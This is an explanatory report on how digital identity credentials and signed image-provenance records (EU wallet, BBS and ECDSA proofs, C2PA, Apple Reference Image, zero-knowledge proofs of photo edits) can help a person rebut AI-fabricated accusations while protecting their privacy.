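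| BBS | ECDSA, with a simpler proof | 350 ms | 125 kB | Issuers |
| BBS | ECDSA, with a more compact proof | 350 ms | 1.5 kB | Issuers |
| ECDSA | ECDSA | 400 ms | 300 kB | Neither |

All four are fast enough for Ana, who would hardly notice the difference between 10 and 400 milliseconds when answering an accusation. She cares more about whether any authority will issue credentials her wallet can use this way.

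### The European Digital Identity Wallet

A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer residents at least one digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. Use is voluntary and generally free, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from RIA, Estonia's information system authority. Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, said at the start of December that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission was still working on certification requirements. In a document quoted in Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*, the EU's cybersecurity agency had reported that nobody had deployed or certified a wallet by early 2026.

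The regulation requires that issuers and other parties be unable to obtain data that lets them track or link what people do with their wallets. The wallet must also support techniques that ensure "unlinkability" when a transaction doesn't require identification. The published text originally said "unlikeability", which the EU corrected in April 2025.

In 2024 a group of cryptographers objected in *Cryptographers' Feedback on the EU Digital Identity’s ARF #200*, reposted by prplcdclnw, that the proposed technical design could not meet this standard because it relied on methods never meant for the purpose. They saw no way to fix it without a larger redesign and recommended BBS. Clive Robinson, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Security Analysis of the EU’s Digital Wallet* (2024), pointed out that BBS is not secure against quantum computers.

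Robinson's objection is correct, but a quantum computer would threaten a credential's reliability more than its holder's privacy. Flamini and colleagues explain that it could break the guarantee against false proofs but could not expose the hidden facts. ECDSA has the same weakness. Longfellow's proof method relies only on hashes, which should withstand quantum computers, but someone who forged the ECDSA signature inside the proof could still prove a false fact. If Ana published a BBS or ECDSA proof today, sceptics might one day reasonably ask whether she made it before such forgeries became possible.

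The EU has accepted part of the cryptographers' criticism. Its architecture document, as quoted in *libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026), now states that salted hashes cannot fully prevent issuers from linking showings and that zero-knowledge proofs are the only workable remedy. The Commission is testing such proofs for age verification. Bormann and Lehmann report that two types, one based on BBS and the other on ECDSA, are under consideration for a second version of the wallet, and that the European standards body ETSI is working on standards for them.

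For now, the design relies on ordinary signatures and single-use copies. Flamini and colleagues give two reasons, both concerning the national identity credential, which has been the main focus so far. The credential may use only cryptography on an approved EU list, which does not include zero-knowledge proofs, and it needs secure hardware that does not yet support them. Bormann and Lehmann suggest that the regulation's goals are out of reach with the technology the technical framework requires.

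Flamini and colleagues consider the main technical obstacles solved, though they acknowledge that standardisation is unfinished. They helped design the solutions, so they have a stake in that judgment. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups warn the safeguards are not ready and the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. Until the EU adopts zero-knowledge proofs, an issuer and a verifier who work together can still link each use of a wallet to its holder.

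### Which fabrications a credential can answer

A credential works best against a false claim about a status that a trusted issuer records. Ana could answer the forged letter by showing that she has a valid licence. Someone targeted by a forged deportation order could show their citizenship or right of residence without giving a document number or address. Someone described as 16 in a fake profile could show that they are over 18.

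Proving that something is absent from a record is harder, because the holder chooses which facts to show. John Doe's credential lists two nationalities, American and German. If a rumour claimed he was secretly German, he could reveal only the American one without showing anything false. In this example the verifier can see that the list has two entries, but an issuer could add decoy hashes to hide how many are real. To disprove a false rumour like this, a person needs the issuer to sign a complete statement, such as "no other nationality on record".

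A criminal-record certificate is a complete statement of this kind, but it covers only what the record contained on the day of issue. If a synthetic photograph shows Ana under arrest in March, a certificate from January cannot disprove this. One from June would show that she has no conviction, but it would not rule out an arrest, since police might have released her without charge.

A person with an old conviction for shoplifting could not prove a clean record even if the arrest photograph was fake. They could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they had no conviction for bribery and keep the shoplifting private. But people would probably wonder why they had proved something so narrow when others could show that they had no convictions at all.

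The issuer can also be wrong. Hungary's asylum register recorded the wrong sex for the man in the *Deldits* case, so a credential based on it would have given him a valid proof of false information. A digital signature on Brigitte Macron's birth certificate would not persuade people who deny that she is the person it names.

Credentials do little against a fabricated recording of an act. No authority keeps a record of bribes Ana didn't take, so none can issue a credential showing that she took none. Credentials are just as useless against the undated nude. Camera makers and news organisations can use them to sign their own pictures, but this only helps establish the origin of genuine images.

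### Hiding which clinic signed

If the clinic signed a record of Ana's visit, she would have an alibi against the hotel video. The clinic could sign it in June, after the video appeared, as long as its records from March were reliable. Those records would have to show that she attended, since people miss appointments, and that someone had checked her identity.

Ana could reveal her name, the date and the time, and withhold the doctor and the department. But SD-JWT always reveals the issuer's name, and an ordinary BBS proof always reveals the issuer's public key, so the credential would still reveal the clinic. Fett and colleagues describe the same problem with a vaccination record from a drug rehabilitation centre, which suggests its holder may have a substance use disorder. They propose that a group of issuers share one name.

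Flamini and colleagues propose a way to hide the issuer of a BBS credential without requiring issuers to change anything. The verifier lists the issuers it trusts. Ana's wallet converts her credential into one that matches a disguised version of the clinic's public key, then proves in zero knowledge that the disguised key came from one of the keys on the list. The verifier learns that some issuer on the list signed the record, but not which one. The proof is under 5 kB for 64 issuers. For lists of more than about 1,000 issuers, they have another method whose proof size does not grow with the list, but it requires a trusted third party to certify the issuers' keys.

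How well this protects Ana depends on who is on the list. If all 64 issuers are clinics, the verifier still learns that she visited a clinic. If the list also includes cinemas, gyms, libraries and railway companies, the health visit is better hidden, though not among every issuer listed, because most of the libraries would be closed at 21:00. If Ana also reveals which city she was in, and only one issuer on the list operates there, the verifier learns which one signed her record. The record would need a neutral label such as "attended in person", because only a clinic would sign an "appointment with a doctor".

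A mixed list also weakens the evidence. Suppose a gym on the list lets members check in by scanning a card, without checking who holds it. A guilty person could get a false alibi by giving a friend the card. Since the verifier can't tell whether the gym or the clinic signed Ana's record, it has to treat her proof as no more reliable than a record from the gym. A verifier that wants good evidence will therefore prefer a short list of careful issuers, even though a long and varied list is better for Ana's privacy.

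### More requests for proof

People may ask for proof more often when it is easy to give. In July 2025 the EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, argued that zero-knowledge proofs do not stop verifiers from asking for facts they don't need, or from asking repeatedly. Someone who now shows a physical ID two or three times a week might have to prove their age to several websites every day. The proofs also don't hide other identifying information, such as the person's IP address.

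Repeated questions can reveal a fact that each proof was supposed to hide. If a website asks a user every day whether she is over 18, it learns her exact date of birth when the answer changes from no to yes. A verifier that can choose its questions can find the date much faster by asking whether she was born before the middle of the century, then halving the remaining range with each question. Sixteen answers are enough to identify any date in a century, because a century has about 36,500 days and 2<sup>16</sup> is 65,536. Unlinkable proofs do not help if she is logged in to the same account each time.

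Some people have no credential to show. The EFF warns that constant checks could shut people without an ID out of parts of the internet. Researchers at Brave, a maker of a privacy-focused web browser, raise a similar concern in *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification* and add that a system built on central authorities creates new points of control. If many accused people start answering with credentials, those who have none will also face the pressure of unraveling.

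Lawmakers can limit what verifiers ask for, and the EFF says that legal protections matter as much as the digital IDs. Under the EU's wallet regulation, companies and public bodies that want data from wallets must register and state in advance which data they will request, and they may not ask for anything else. They must accept a pseudonym unless the law requires identification. Services may not disadvantage people who choose not to use a wallet.

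These rules are useful against a website that wants a birth date when "over 18" would do. Their effect will depend on enforcement, because a company could register to request more data than it needs and wait to see whether anyone objects. They protect Ana less, since the strangers who want her to answer the forged letter can demand proof in a comment without requesting anything from her wallet. Her employer, the council, is easier to regulate. A law could forbid it from asking for a criminal-record credential every time someone posts a new accusation, but a manager could still hint that it would be wise to offer one.

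## Signed records of where an image came from

Ana took a photograph of herself in the clinic's waiting room on the evening of 3 March. She wants a newspaper to print it, with the clinic's sign cropped out, in answer to the hotel video, but sceptics will say that she made it with AI last week. Content provenance standards address that objection. If her phone supports one, it attaches a signed record of the picture's origin, which anyone can check later.

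The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Sony and the BBC. The public name for its records is Content Credentials.

### Inside a manifest

Each signed record is a *manifest*. Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a manifest starts with *assertions*, which are separate statements about the file, such as the camera model, the time or a list of edits. One assertion must contain a hash that ties the manifest to the picture. A *claim* then lists the assertions with a hash of each, and the camera or software signs the claim. This is much like the signed list of hashes in a digital driving licence.

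The signature comes with a *certificate*, in which a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to the signer. The signer is normally a device or program, not the photographer. Software that checks the signature looks for the authority on a list of trusted authorities, and C2PA maintains a default list.

Changing a single pixel breaks the link between a picture and its manifest. An editing program that supports C2PA therefore adds a second manifest, which describes the edit and lists the earlier picture as an *ingredient*. The first manifest stays in the file, so a picture can carry a chain of manifests back to the camera.

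AI generators can sign their output in the same way. A field called *digitalSourceType* has separate standard values for camera captures, media generated by a trained model, and mixtures of the two. According to Privacy Guides' *The Power of Digital Provenance in the Age of AI*, pictures made with ChatGPT carry manifests naming OpenAI as their origin. If the hotel video had such a label, Ana could point to the generator's signed statement without revealing anything about herself. But the blogger could remove the label by recording his screen.

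### From a phone to a newspaper

On its way to the newspaper's readers, Ana's photograph passes through several hands, and readers have to trust each of them for something different.

| Step | What the record gains | What readers must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The phone takes the picture | Device, time, perhaps location | The phone signs only what its sensor captured |
| An authority certifies the phone's key | A certificate | The authority certifies only genuine devices |
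| Ana crops the picture | The crop, with the original as ingredient | The editing program records every change |
| The newspaper resizes and publishes it | The resizing and the newspaper's signature | The newspaper checked the story behind the picture |
| A reader's software checks the file | Nothing | The software checks every signature and certificate |

None of these signatures confirms that the room is a clinic or that the woman in it is Ana. The specification separates assertions that the signer vouches for from those it only passes on, such as text a person typed. If Ana types "waiting room, 3 March" into a caption field, the phone's signature is not evidence that the caption is true.

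The time needs separate evidence because a phone's clock can be wrong. C2PA encourages signers to get a *trusted time-stamp* from an outside service, which shows that the signature existed by a certain moment. A stamp from 21:04 on 3 March would prove that Ana did not make the picture last week, but on its own it would not rule out that she took the picture in February and signed it in March.

The chain also needs every program along the way to support the standard. When Privacy Guides edited signed pictures in programs that didn't support it, the credentials became unreadable. If the newspaper resized the picture with an old tool that lacked this support, Ana's record would be lost.

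### What a manifest gives away and how to redact it

The phone's location assertion could give the coordinates of the clinic, which Ana wants to hide. The time and phone model might also help someone trying to work out who runs a pseudonymous account. Manifests often include a thumbnail too, so Ana may crop the sign out of the photograph but leave it visible in the thumbnail of the original.

A person's name appears in a manifest only if someone adds it. *Identity Assertion* (2024), a companion specification, describes how people can prove that they control a digital identity and attach their role, such as photographer, to the manifest.

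C2PA allows *redaction*, which works as follows when Ana removes her location:

1. Her editing program deletes the location assertion from the phone's manifest or overwrites it with zeros.
2. It leaves the phone's claim alone, because any change would break the phone's signature. The claim still contains the hash of the missing assertion.
3. It adds a new manifest that lists what it removed, and signs that.

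A reader can then check the rest of the record and see which type of assertion is missing. Programs are not allowed to redact the list of edits or the hash that ties the manifest to the photograph, so Ana can hide where she was but not that she cropped the photograph.

Someone who suspects the clinic could test guesses at its coordinates against the leftover hash. To prevent this, C2PA lets software put a random salt of 16 or 32 bytes inside each assertion, as digital driving licences do. Removing the location also removes the salt.

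Other copies of the full record may survive. Some services keep copies of manifests in a database so that missing ones can be recovered, and they match an image to its manifest using an invisible watermark or a perceptual hash. If such a database held Ana's original manifest, anyone with the published photograph might be able to look up the clinic. C2PA recommends in its guidance for developers that these services let creators redact a stored manifest or choose which version the public can query.

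### Who can link a signer's pictures

Signed pictures can be linkable, just as credentials can. If Ana also posts photographs of suspicious building sites under a pseudonym, and her phone signs them with the same key as the waiting-room photograph, the building contractor can discover who is behind the account. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes four ways to prevent some or all of this linking.

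| Method | Can viewers link two pictures? | Can the issuer recognise the certificate? | Does the current standard support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-made certificate | Yes | There is no issuer | Yes |
| Single-use certificates | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS signatures | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof over a certificate | No | No | Partly |

With a *self-made certificate*, Ana vouches for her own key. Viewers can see that the same person signed all her pictures without learning who she is, which Paquin thinks would suit an anonymous artist like Banksy. The certificate won't convince sceptics about the waiting room, because no outside party has confirmed that the key belongs to a camera.

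Google chose *single-use certificates* for its Pixel 10 phones, which sign every JPEG photograph taken with the built-in camera app. Each key signs only one picture, so the contractor could not link pictures by comparing their keys. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, say that Google cannot link the pictures either. A Pixel gets its certificates by proving that it is a genuine phone running a genuine app, without a user account, and Google's policy is not to log information such as IP addresses that could tie a certificate to a person.

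Paquin nevertheless lists single-use certificates, like single-use copies of a driving licence, as recognisable by their issuer. Ana's privacy from Google therefore depends on Google following its policy, and she can't check whether it does. This is probably good enough for most people, but a photographer whose government can pressure the issuer has reason to want stronger protection.

*BBS signatures* would give that photographer more privacy. Paquin describes someone documenting human rights abuses who wants to show that they work for an agency such as Reuters. The agency prefers not to be able to identify them, so that nobody can force it to. A BBS proof could reveal the affiliation and hide the rest. But the standard accepts only conventional certificates for the signature on a claim. A photographer could add a BBS credential to a manifest today, but the ordinary signature beside it would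 still be traceable.

Under the last option, the camera signs in the usual way. Software later replaces the signature with a *zero-knowledge proof* that a valid signature exists and that a trusted authority issued its certificate. The proof can also hide which authority issued the certificate, as long as that authority belongs to a known group. Camera makers and issuers would not have to change anything. Paquin has built a prototype, but existing checking software cannot read the result without modification.

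Anonymity makes mistakes harder to correct, though. The proof shows that the certificate was valid when the software created it. If the manufacturer later finds that someone has tampered with a camera and revokes its certificate, nobody can tell which anonymised pictures came from that camera, because the proof hides the serial number.

### Apple's Reference Image and the Birthmark Standard

Apple (2026) criticises C2PA because a failure anywhere in the editing chain can compromise the record without viewers noticing, and because a manifest can tie a picture to a device or a person. Apple released its own system, Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026.

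Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, describes how the feature works. In a special mode, the camera sensor signs the raw data before any software processes it. The user can later send this "digital negative" to Apple's servers, which check the signature, turn the data into a viewable picture with as little processing as possible, and sign the picture. Every Reference Image carries the same Apple signature, so viewers cannot use it to link two pictures. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, considers this the most reliable method of capture so far.

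Apple's system also dates a picture better than a single time-stamp would. In a passage quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026), Apple explains that the phone fetches a signed time-stamp every 15 minutes on average and another just after the user takes a picture. Apple guarantees that the picture was taken between the two. For example, a picture with stamps from 20:50 and 21:04 on 3 March could not be from February.

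Users have to trust Apple in return. Apple promises to avoid any *public* link between pictures from the same sensor, but it can revoke all of them, so presumably some record connects them internally. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same worry about how much the anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Ana has a more immediate problem. A Reference Image shows everything the sensor captured, so using one to back up her cropped photograph would reveal the clinic's sign.

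*The Birthmark Standard* (Ryan, February 2026) proposes keeping the record outside the picture and dividing the private information between several parties. The camera computes a hash of the pixels and an encrypted token derived from tiny manufacturing differences in its sensor. A server, which cannot decrypt the token, passes it to the manufacturer, which confirms that the camera is genuine but never receives the pixel hash. The record then goes onto a blockchain, a shared ledger that press-freedom and fact-checking groups would run. People looking at the ledger see the hash of the picture but nothing about the camera.

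Ryan reports a formal proof that the manufacturer cannot link a camera to a picture, but one part of the design makes that doubtful. The manufacturer signs a hash of the whole record, and the ledger publishes the record. A manufacturer that kept those hashes could apparently recompute them from the public entries and learn which camera took which picture, unless the published entries omit something that was hashed.

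A second difficulty is that social media platforms compress pictures. Ryan says the system works on compressed pictures, as it must, but the pixel hash is an ordinary SHA-256 hash, which changes when compression alters the pixels. A compressed copy would therefore need its own ledger entry linked to the original's. So far Ryan has tested the design on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with a camera sensor attached.

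### Lost records and false ones

Manifests often disappear before anyone sees them, because social media platforms usually discard the attached data when they compress or convert a picture. Ryan says this affects the vast majority of shared images, but he designed a rival system and so has an interest in saying so. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with a manifest to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it did so in the description.

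Cameras have also signed pictures they did not take. In August 2025, Nikon launched a signing service for its Z6III camera, mainly for news organisations and creators. Within days, a photographer named Adam Horshack found that, in multiple-exposure mode, the camera would sign a picture taken with a different one. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he later got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

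Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued, but a camera that never connected to Nikon's cloud could keep signing. More seriously, the common checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted the pug picture. When Horshack switched the check on, his pictures failed it. Nikon could not change the default on its own, because other people maintain the tools.

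A year later, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed the same problem on phones, with an AI-generated image that C2PA checking software accepts as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app.

A forger can get a valid signature for a fabricated image without tampering with the camera, by photographing the image on a screen. The signature is valid because the sensor did capture that light. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can check that the subject is three-dimensional in still pictures but not in video. Apple's servers examine the raw data for signs of fraud, but Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether this includes checking for photographed screens.

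These failures are more dangerous to Ana than a missing manifest. If the blogger displayed a frame of the hotel video on a good monitor and photographed it, he could publish a still of her with the envelope, along with a valid record showing that a real camera took the picture.

### Adoption and legal duties

By December 2026 a fair number of devices could sign pictures, though most people did not own one. Leica's M11-P was the first camera to support C2PA, and the Pixel 10 was the first Pixel line to sign every photograph by default. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony had opened its service to individual photographers. Apple's signing mode is optional and works only on the iPhone 18 Pro models. Gregory lists Google, OpenAI and TikTok among the companies that use the C2PA standard. The press standards body IPTC publishes a list of verified news publishers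 whose signatures checking software can recognise.

California has gone further than the EU, whose AI Act concentrates on marking AI output. The state's AI Transparency Act has three sets of duties, on a timetable that lawmakers revised in October 2025 through a bill called AB 853:

- Since 2 August 2026, companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users must put a hidden, machine-readable disclosure in the images, video and audio they produce, and offer a free tool that detects it.
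- From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must check content for provenance data in a widely adopted format, tell users when it is there and let them inspect it. As far as is technically feasible, they must not knowingly strip it.
- Makers of cameras, phones and recorders must build in signed or hidden records of the manufacturer, the device model and the time. This applies to devices first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028. The record must be on by default, but users get a choice.

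The ban on stripping could make the biggest difference to Ana, because her newspaper photograph would keep its manifest when readers shared it. The ban covers only *system* provenance data, which nobody could reasonably connect to a particular user, so a platform may still remove her name or anything that identifies her phone. None of these duties requires anyone to show that a picture is true.

### Whether labels change what people believe

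In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues tested how provenance details affected the way 595 people in the United States and Britain judged images and videos of the kind that circulate on social media. The details often made participants doubt deceptive content, especially when the record showed that someone had combined several pictures. But an incomplete or invalid record also led some to disbelieve honest content. Many participants confused the record's reliability with the picture's.

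Ana's redacted manifest has a visible gap where the location was, and some readers may treat the gap as a sign that the photograph is false.

Labels also affect how people judge unlabelled content. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false news headlines. Among 5,271 participants, the warnings modestly reduced belief in the marked headlines and increased belief in the unmarked ones. In a second experiment, 1,568 people decided which headlines they would share, and adding a "verified" mark to some true headlines removed the effect on unmarked headlines. Lynch and Hanna give this effect as the reason Google does not label only AI pictures. The experiments used text headlines, so the size of the effect for video is uncertain. But if platforms label some fakes as AI, an unlabelled hotel video may well become more convincing.

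A label may not stop a fake video from influencing people, even when they believe the label. In experiments published in 2026 as *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Participants who received and believed a specific warning that the video was fake still tended to let the confession influence their judgment of the person's guilt.

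### Why a missing signature proves so little

A manifest can support genuine material that the target already has, such as Ana's time-stamped photograph or the clothed picture of the woman whose classmate made AI nudes of her and her friends. If the woman's phone had signed the picture, the manifest would show that it existed before the nudes appeared, which would strengthen the case that her classmate had edited it.

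A manifest cannot show that somebody else's unsigned video is fake, because most genuine videos are unsigned too. How much viewers can infer from a missing signature depends on how many genuine pictures are signed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are fake and none of the fakes is signed. If no genuine pictures are signed either, an unsigned picture has a 1% chance of being fake. If 90% of genuine pictures are signed, that chance rises to about 9%.

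| Share of genuine pictures signed | Genuine pictures left unsigned | Chance that an unsigned picture is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,801 | 1% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 2% |
| 99% | 99 | 50% |
| 99.9% | about 10 | 91% |

If a share *p* of all pictures are fake and a share *s* of the genuine ones are signed, the chance that an unsigned picture is fake is *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)]. Signing half of all genuine pictures would hardly help Ana. The missing signature on the hotel video would become useful evidence only once nearly everyone signed.

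Paquin and Privacy Guides both compare this prospect to the web's move to HTTPS, the encrypted connection that is now standard. Once almost every site had it, browsers could warn people about the rest. But while an old website can still get a certificate, this kind of signature has to be made when a photo is taken, so existing family albums and news archives would remain unsigned.

Pictures from people who cannot safely sign would also look suspicious. In the third row of the table, 99 genuine pictures look just as suspicious as the 100 fakes. Some would come from people with old phones, and others from protesters and whistleblowers who turned signing off because they did not trust the issuer to keep their identity secret. The woman in the Iowa case received a recording of her own abuse, and police never recovered the device that made it. She would have had a harder time convincing jurors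 if they had come to expect a manifest on every real video.

Anonymous signatures would reduce this problem for people who have a suitable device and dare to use it. They would help people less with recordings they receive from others, because whoever made the recording decides whether to sign it.

Near-universal signing would also make a successful forgery more damaging. If forgers got 10 of their 100 fakes signed while 99% of genuine pictures were signed, only about one signed picture in a thousand would be fake. Viewers would have good reason to believe any signed picture, so the ten people targeted by the signed fakes would find it very hard to persuade them otherwise.

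## Proving that a photo is genuine while hiding part of it

When Ana crops out or blurs the clinic's sign in her waiting-room photograph, she breaks the phone's signature. Under C2PA, readers must then trust the editing program as well as the phone. A zero-knowledge proof can remove the need to trust the program by showing that the cropped picture came from a photograph the phone signed, without revealing the clinic's sign.

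### What the proof establishes

Datta, Chen and Boneh, in *VerITAS*, define the claim using five items, two of which stay secret:

| Item | In Ana's case | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| *x*, the published picture | The cropped photograph | Everyone |
| *f*, the edits | "Crop to this rectangle" | Everyone |
| *vk*, the camera's public key | Her phone's key | Everyone |
| *w*, the original picture | The photograph with the sign | Ana |
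| *σ*, the signature on the original | Her phone's signature | Ana |

The proof shows that Ana knows a *w* and a *σ* for which

*f*(*w*) = *x*, and *σ* is a valid signature on *w* under *vk*.

Without the first condition, she could attach the signature from any photograph she owned to any picture. Without the second, she could start from an AI-generated original.

The edits are public so that readers' software can reject ones that change what a picture shows. Datta and colleagues suggest that browsers accept only edits the Associated Press allows its photographers to make, such as cropping and resizing. A browser following this rule would reject a photo in which an envelope had been painted out.

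### Turning an edit into arithmetic

A proof system checks equations between whole numbers, so every edit has to be written as equations. Suppose Ana's photograph has only four pixels, with the sign on the left and Ana on the right. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255.

| | Left (sign) | Right (Ana) |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 220, 30, 30 | 200, 100, 50 |
| Bottom | 210, 40, 40 | 60, 80, 120 |

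If Ana crops away the left column, the proof needs six equations, one for each colour value she publishes, and none of them includes a value from the left column. In the first, the red value of the top published pixel equals the red value of the original's top right pixel, which is 200.

Now suppose she also converts the crop to greyscale. The usual formula for a grey value is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, which gives 124.2 for the top pixel, so she publishes 124. The proof system cannot handle fractions directly. Dziembowski, Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh, in *VIMz*, therefore multiply everything by 1,000 and check that

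|299 × 200 + 587 × 100 + 114 × 50 − 1,000 × 124| < 1,000.

The left side is 200, so the pixel passes. A published value of 125 would also pass, because the check allows rounding in either direction, but 126 would fail.

A program can turn a "less than" condition into an equation. *ZK-IMG* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) gives the example *a*(*a* − 1)(*a* − 2)(*a* − 3) = 0, which holds only if *a* is 0, 1, 2 or 3. For longer ranges, the proof system can check that a hidden number appears in a table of allowed values.

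### Why hashing costs so much

These equations don't connect the four pixels to anything a phone captured, so the proof also has to hash the whole original and show that the phone signed the result. The sign's pixels go into that hash too, so Ana saves little work by cropping out most of the picture.

A 30-megapixel photograph contains 90 million colour values, or 90 MB. SHA-256 processes data in blocks of 64 bytes, so hashing the photograph would take about 1.4 million blocks. Each block involves many operations on single bits, which are awkward to write as equations. Proofs about a digital driving licence can use SHA-256 because a licence is much smaller. Kang and colleagues found that hiding the original by hashing it inside the proof can add up to 20 times the computation needed to prove the edit alone.

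Designers therefore look for hashes that suit proof systems better. One is Poseidon, which uses only additions and multiplications. Even so, Datta and colleagues' server could not complete a Poseidon proof for a one-megapixel photograph. Their solution is to shrink the picture first with a *lattice hash*:

*h* = *A* · *v* (mod *q*)

Here *v* lists all the values of one colour, *A* is a public table of random numbers with 128 rows, and *q* is a large prime. The result is 4 KB, which Poseidon can easily reduce to 32 bytes. The proof system adds the 128 rows together with random weights and checks the single resulting equation instead of checking each row. If any row were wrong, that equation would almost certainly fail.

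The lattice hash takes little computation to prove because it is linear, but linearity would also let a forger quickly find another list of numbers with the same hash if the numbers could be any size. The proof must therefore also show that every number lies between 0 and 255, because finding a second list within that range is believed to be infeasible.

### From thumbnails to full-size photographs

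Naveh and Tromer (2016) built the first working system, *PhotoProof*. It handled pictures of up to 128 × 128 pixels, about the size of an icon, and took five minutes per edit. Someone who had only an edited picture and its proof could edit the picture again and extend the proof. Viewers learned that all the edits were on a permitted list, but not which ones had been made.

In 2022, ZK-IMG proved edits to pictures of 1280 × 720 pixels. According to Dziembowski and colleagues, a full proof for sharpening a picture of that size needed more than 300 GB of memory because the software handled the whole picture at once. VerITAS was the first to prove edits to 30-megapixel photographs, but it also needed a large server. Ana would have to rent one and send it the original photo, including the sign.

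Two systems published in 2025 need far less memory. VIMz works through a picture row by row and merges the checks on all the rows into one with a technique called *folding*. It also packs ten pixels into each number it hashes, which reduces the number of hashes by a factor of 30. It does not support rotation, which scatters the pixels of one row across many others. Proving a crop of a 1280 × 720 picture on a laptop took 3 minutes when the crop's position was built into the proof program, and 15 minutes with a program that accepts any position.

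*Efficient Privacy-Preserving Proofs for Image Transformations* (Visconti, Della Monica and colleagues, 2025) presents the other system, which cuts a 30-megapixel photograph into 131 tiles and proves each one separately. A reader's software would have to check all 131 proofs, which takes about a minute. The designers suggest that many readers could skip this, because anyone who finds a bad tile can publish its 800-byte proof, and others can confirm in half a second that it fails. This works only if somebody checks every tile.

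| System | Picture | Time to prove | Memory | Time to check | Proof size | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoProof | 128 × 128 | 5 min | over 2.6 GB | 0.5 s | 2.7 KB | Desktop |
| ZK-IMG | 1280 × 720 | 22 min | 305 GB | 0.01 s | 15 KB | 64-core server |
| VerITAS | 30 MP | under 60 min | 75–120 GB | 2 s | about 155–180 KB | Server |
| Tiles | 30 MP | 38 min | 4.2 GB | 65 s | 105 KB | Laptop |
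| VIMz | 33 MP | 46 min | 3.9 GB | 0.6 s | 10.5 KB | Server |

These figures show the field's progress, but they cannot be used to rank the systems because the tests used different machines and edits. For example, the ZK-IMG row is for sharpening and the VIMz row is for a crop.

Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026) make a fairer comparison in *HyperVerITAS*. They ran their new system and three older ones on the same laptop, an Apple M3 with 36 GB of memory, and cropped away half of each picture.

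| System | Time to prove, 4 MP | Time to prove, 33 MP | Memory, 33 MP | Time to check, 33 MP | Proof size, 33 MP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperVerITAS | 28 s | 7 min | 27 GB | 63 s | 363 MB |
| Tiles | 4 min | 30 min | 3.1 GB | 5 min | 129 KB |
| VIMz | 16 min | 112 min | 9.4 GB | 0.5 s | 11 KB |
| VerITAS | 4 min | Out of memory | – | – | – |

HyperVerITAS is by far the fastest at making proofs, but its proof for a 33-megapixel photograph is more than three times the size of the uncompressed photograph. A second version of HyperVerITAS makes proofs of about 55 KB but ran out of memory above 8 megapixels. VIMz would suit Ana best because she has to make the proof only once and can leave her laptop running for two hours, while thousands of readers may have to download and check it.

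*Towards Trustless Provenance* (Mikołajczyk, Hassanizadeh and Ebrahimi, 2025) extends VIMz to allow edits to chosen regions and makes proving up to 18% faster. Ana could then cover a sign in the middle of the picture, which she couldn't crop out without also removing herself. She should use a solid block of colour, because VIMz makes the settings of an edit public. If she blurred the sign, readers could apply the same blur to the names of local clinics until one matched.

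The main practical obstacle is that VerITAS and VIMz work with a photograph only if the camera signed their special kind of hash, whereas C2PA cameras use standard ones such as SHA-256. The tile system has a version for SHA-256, but proving an edit to a picture of less than one megapixel took 51 minutes, and checking the proof took three. Commercial software cannot yet prove edits. Succinct warns in the documentation for ZCAM, its toolkit for camera apps, that edited photographs fail verification, and it lists proofs of edits as future work.

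### Croppable signatures

If Ana only wants to crop, she can avoid these proofs altogether. Perazzo, Mattei and colleagues (2025), in *JPEGs Just Got Snipped*, use BLS signatures, which have the useful property that many of them can be added together into one. Their method has four steps:

1. The camera divides the photograph into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and creates a new pair of keys for this photograph alone.
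2. It signs each block, together with the block's row and column, using the new secret key. It then uses its permanent key to sign the new public key and the photograph's full size.
3. Ana keeps the blocks she wants to publish and adds their signatures together.
4. A reader's software checks the combined signature against the blocks it can see.

Nobody can rearrange the blocks, because each signature covers its block's position, or insert a block from another photograph, because that block was signed with a different key. A 1024 × 768 pixel picture starts with 12,288 block signatures, but any crop of it needs only the combined signature and the one from the permanent key.

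Adding signatures is much simpler than making a zero-knowledge proof, though Perazzo and colleagues measured only file sizes, not speed. Their prototype used keys with about 80 bits of security, less than the 128 bits designers usually aim for today. Camera makers would also have to adopt the scheme.

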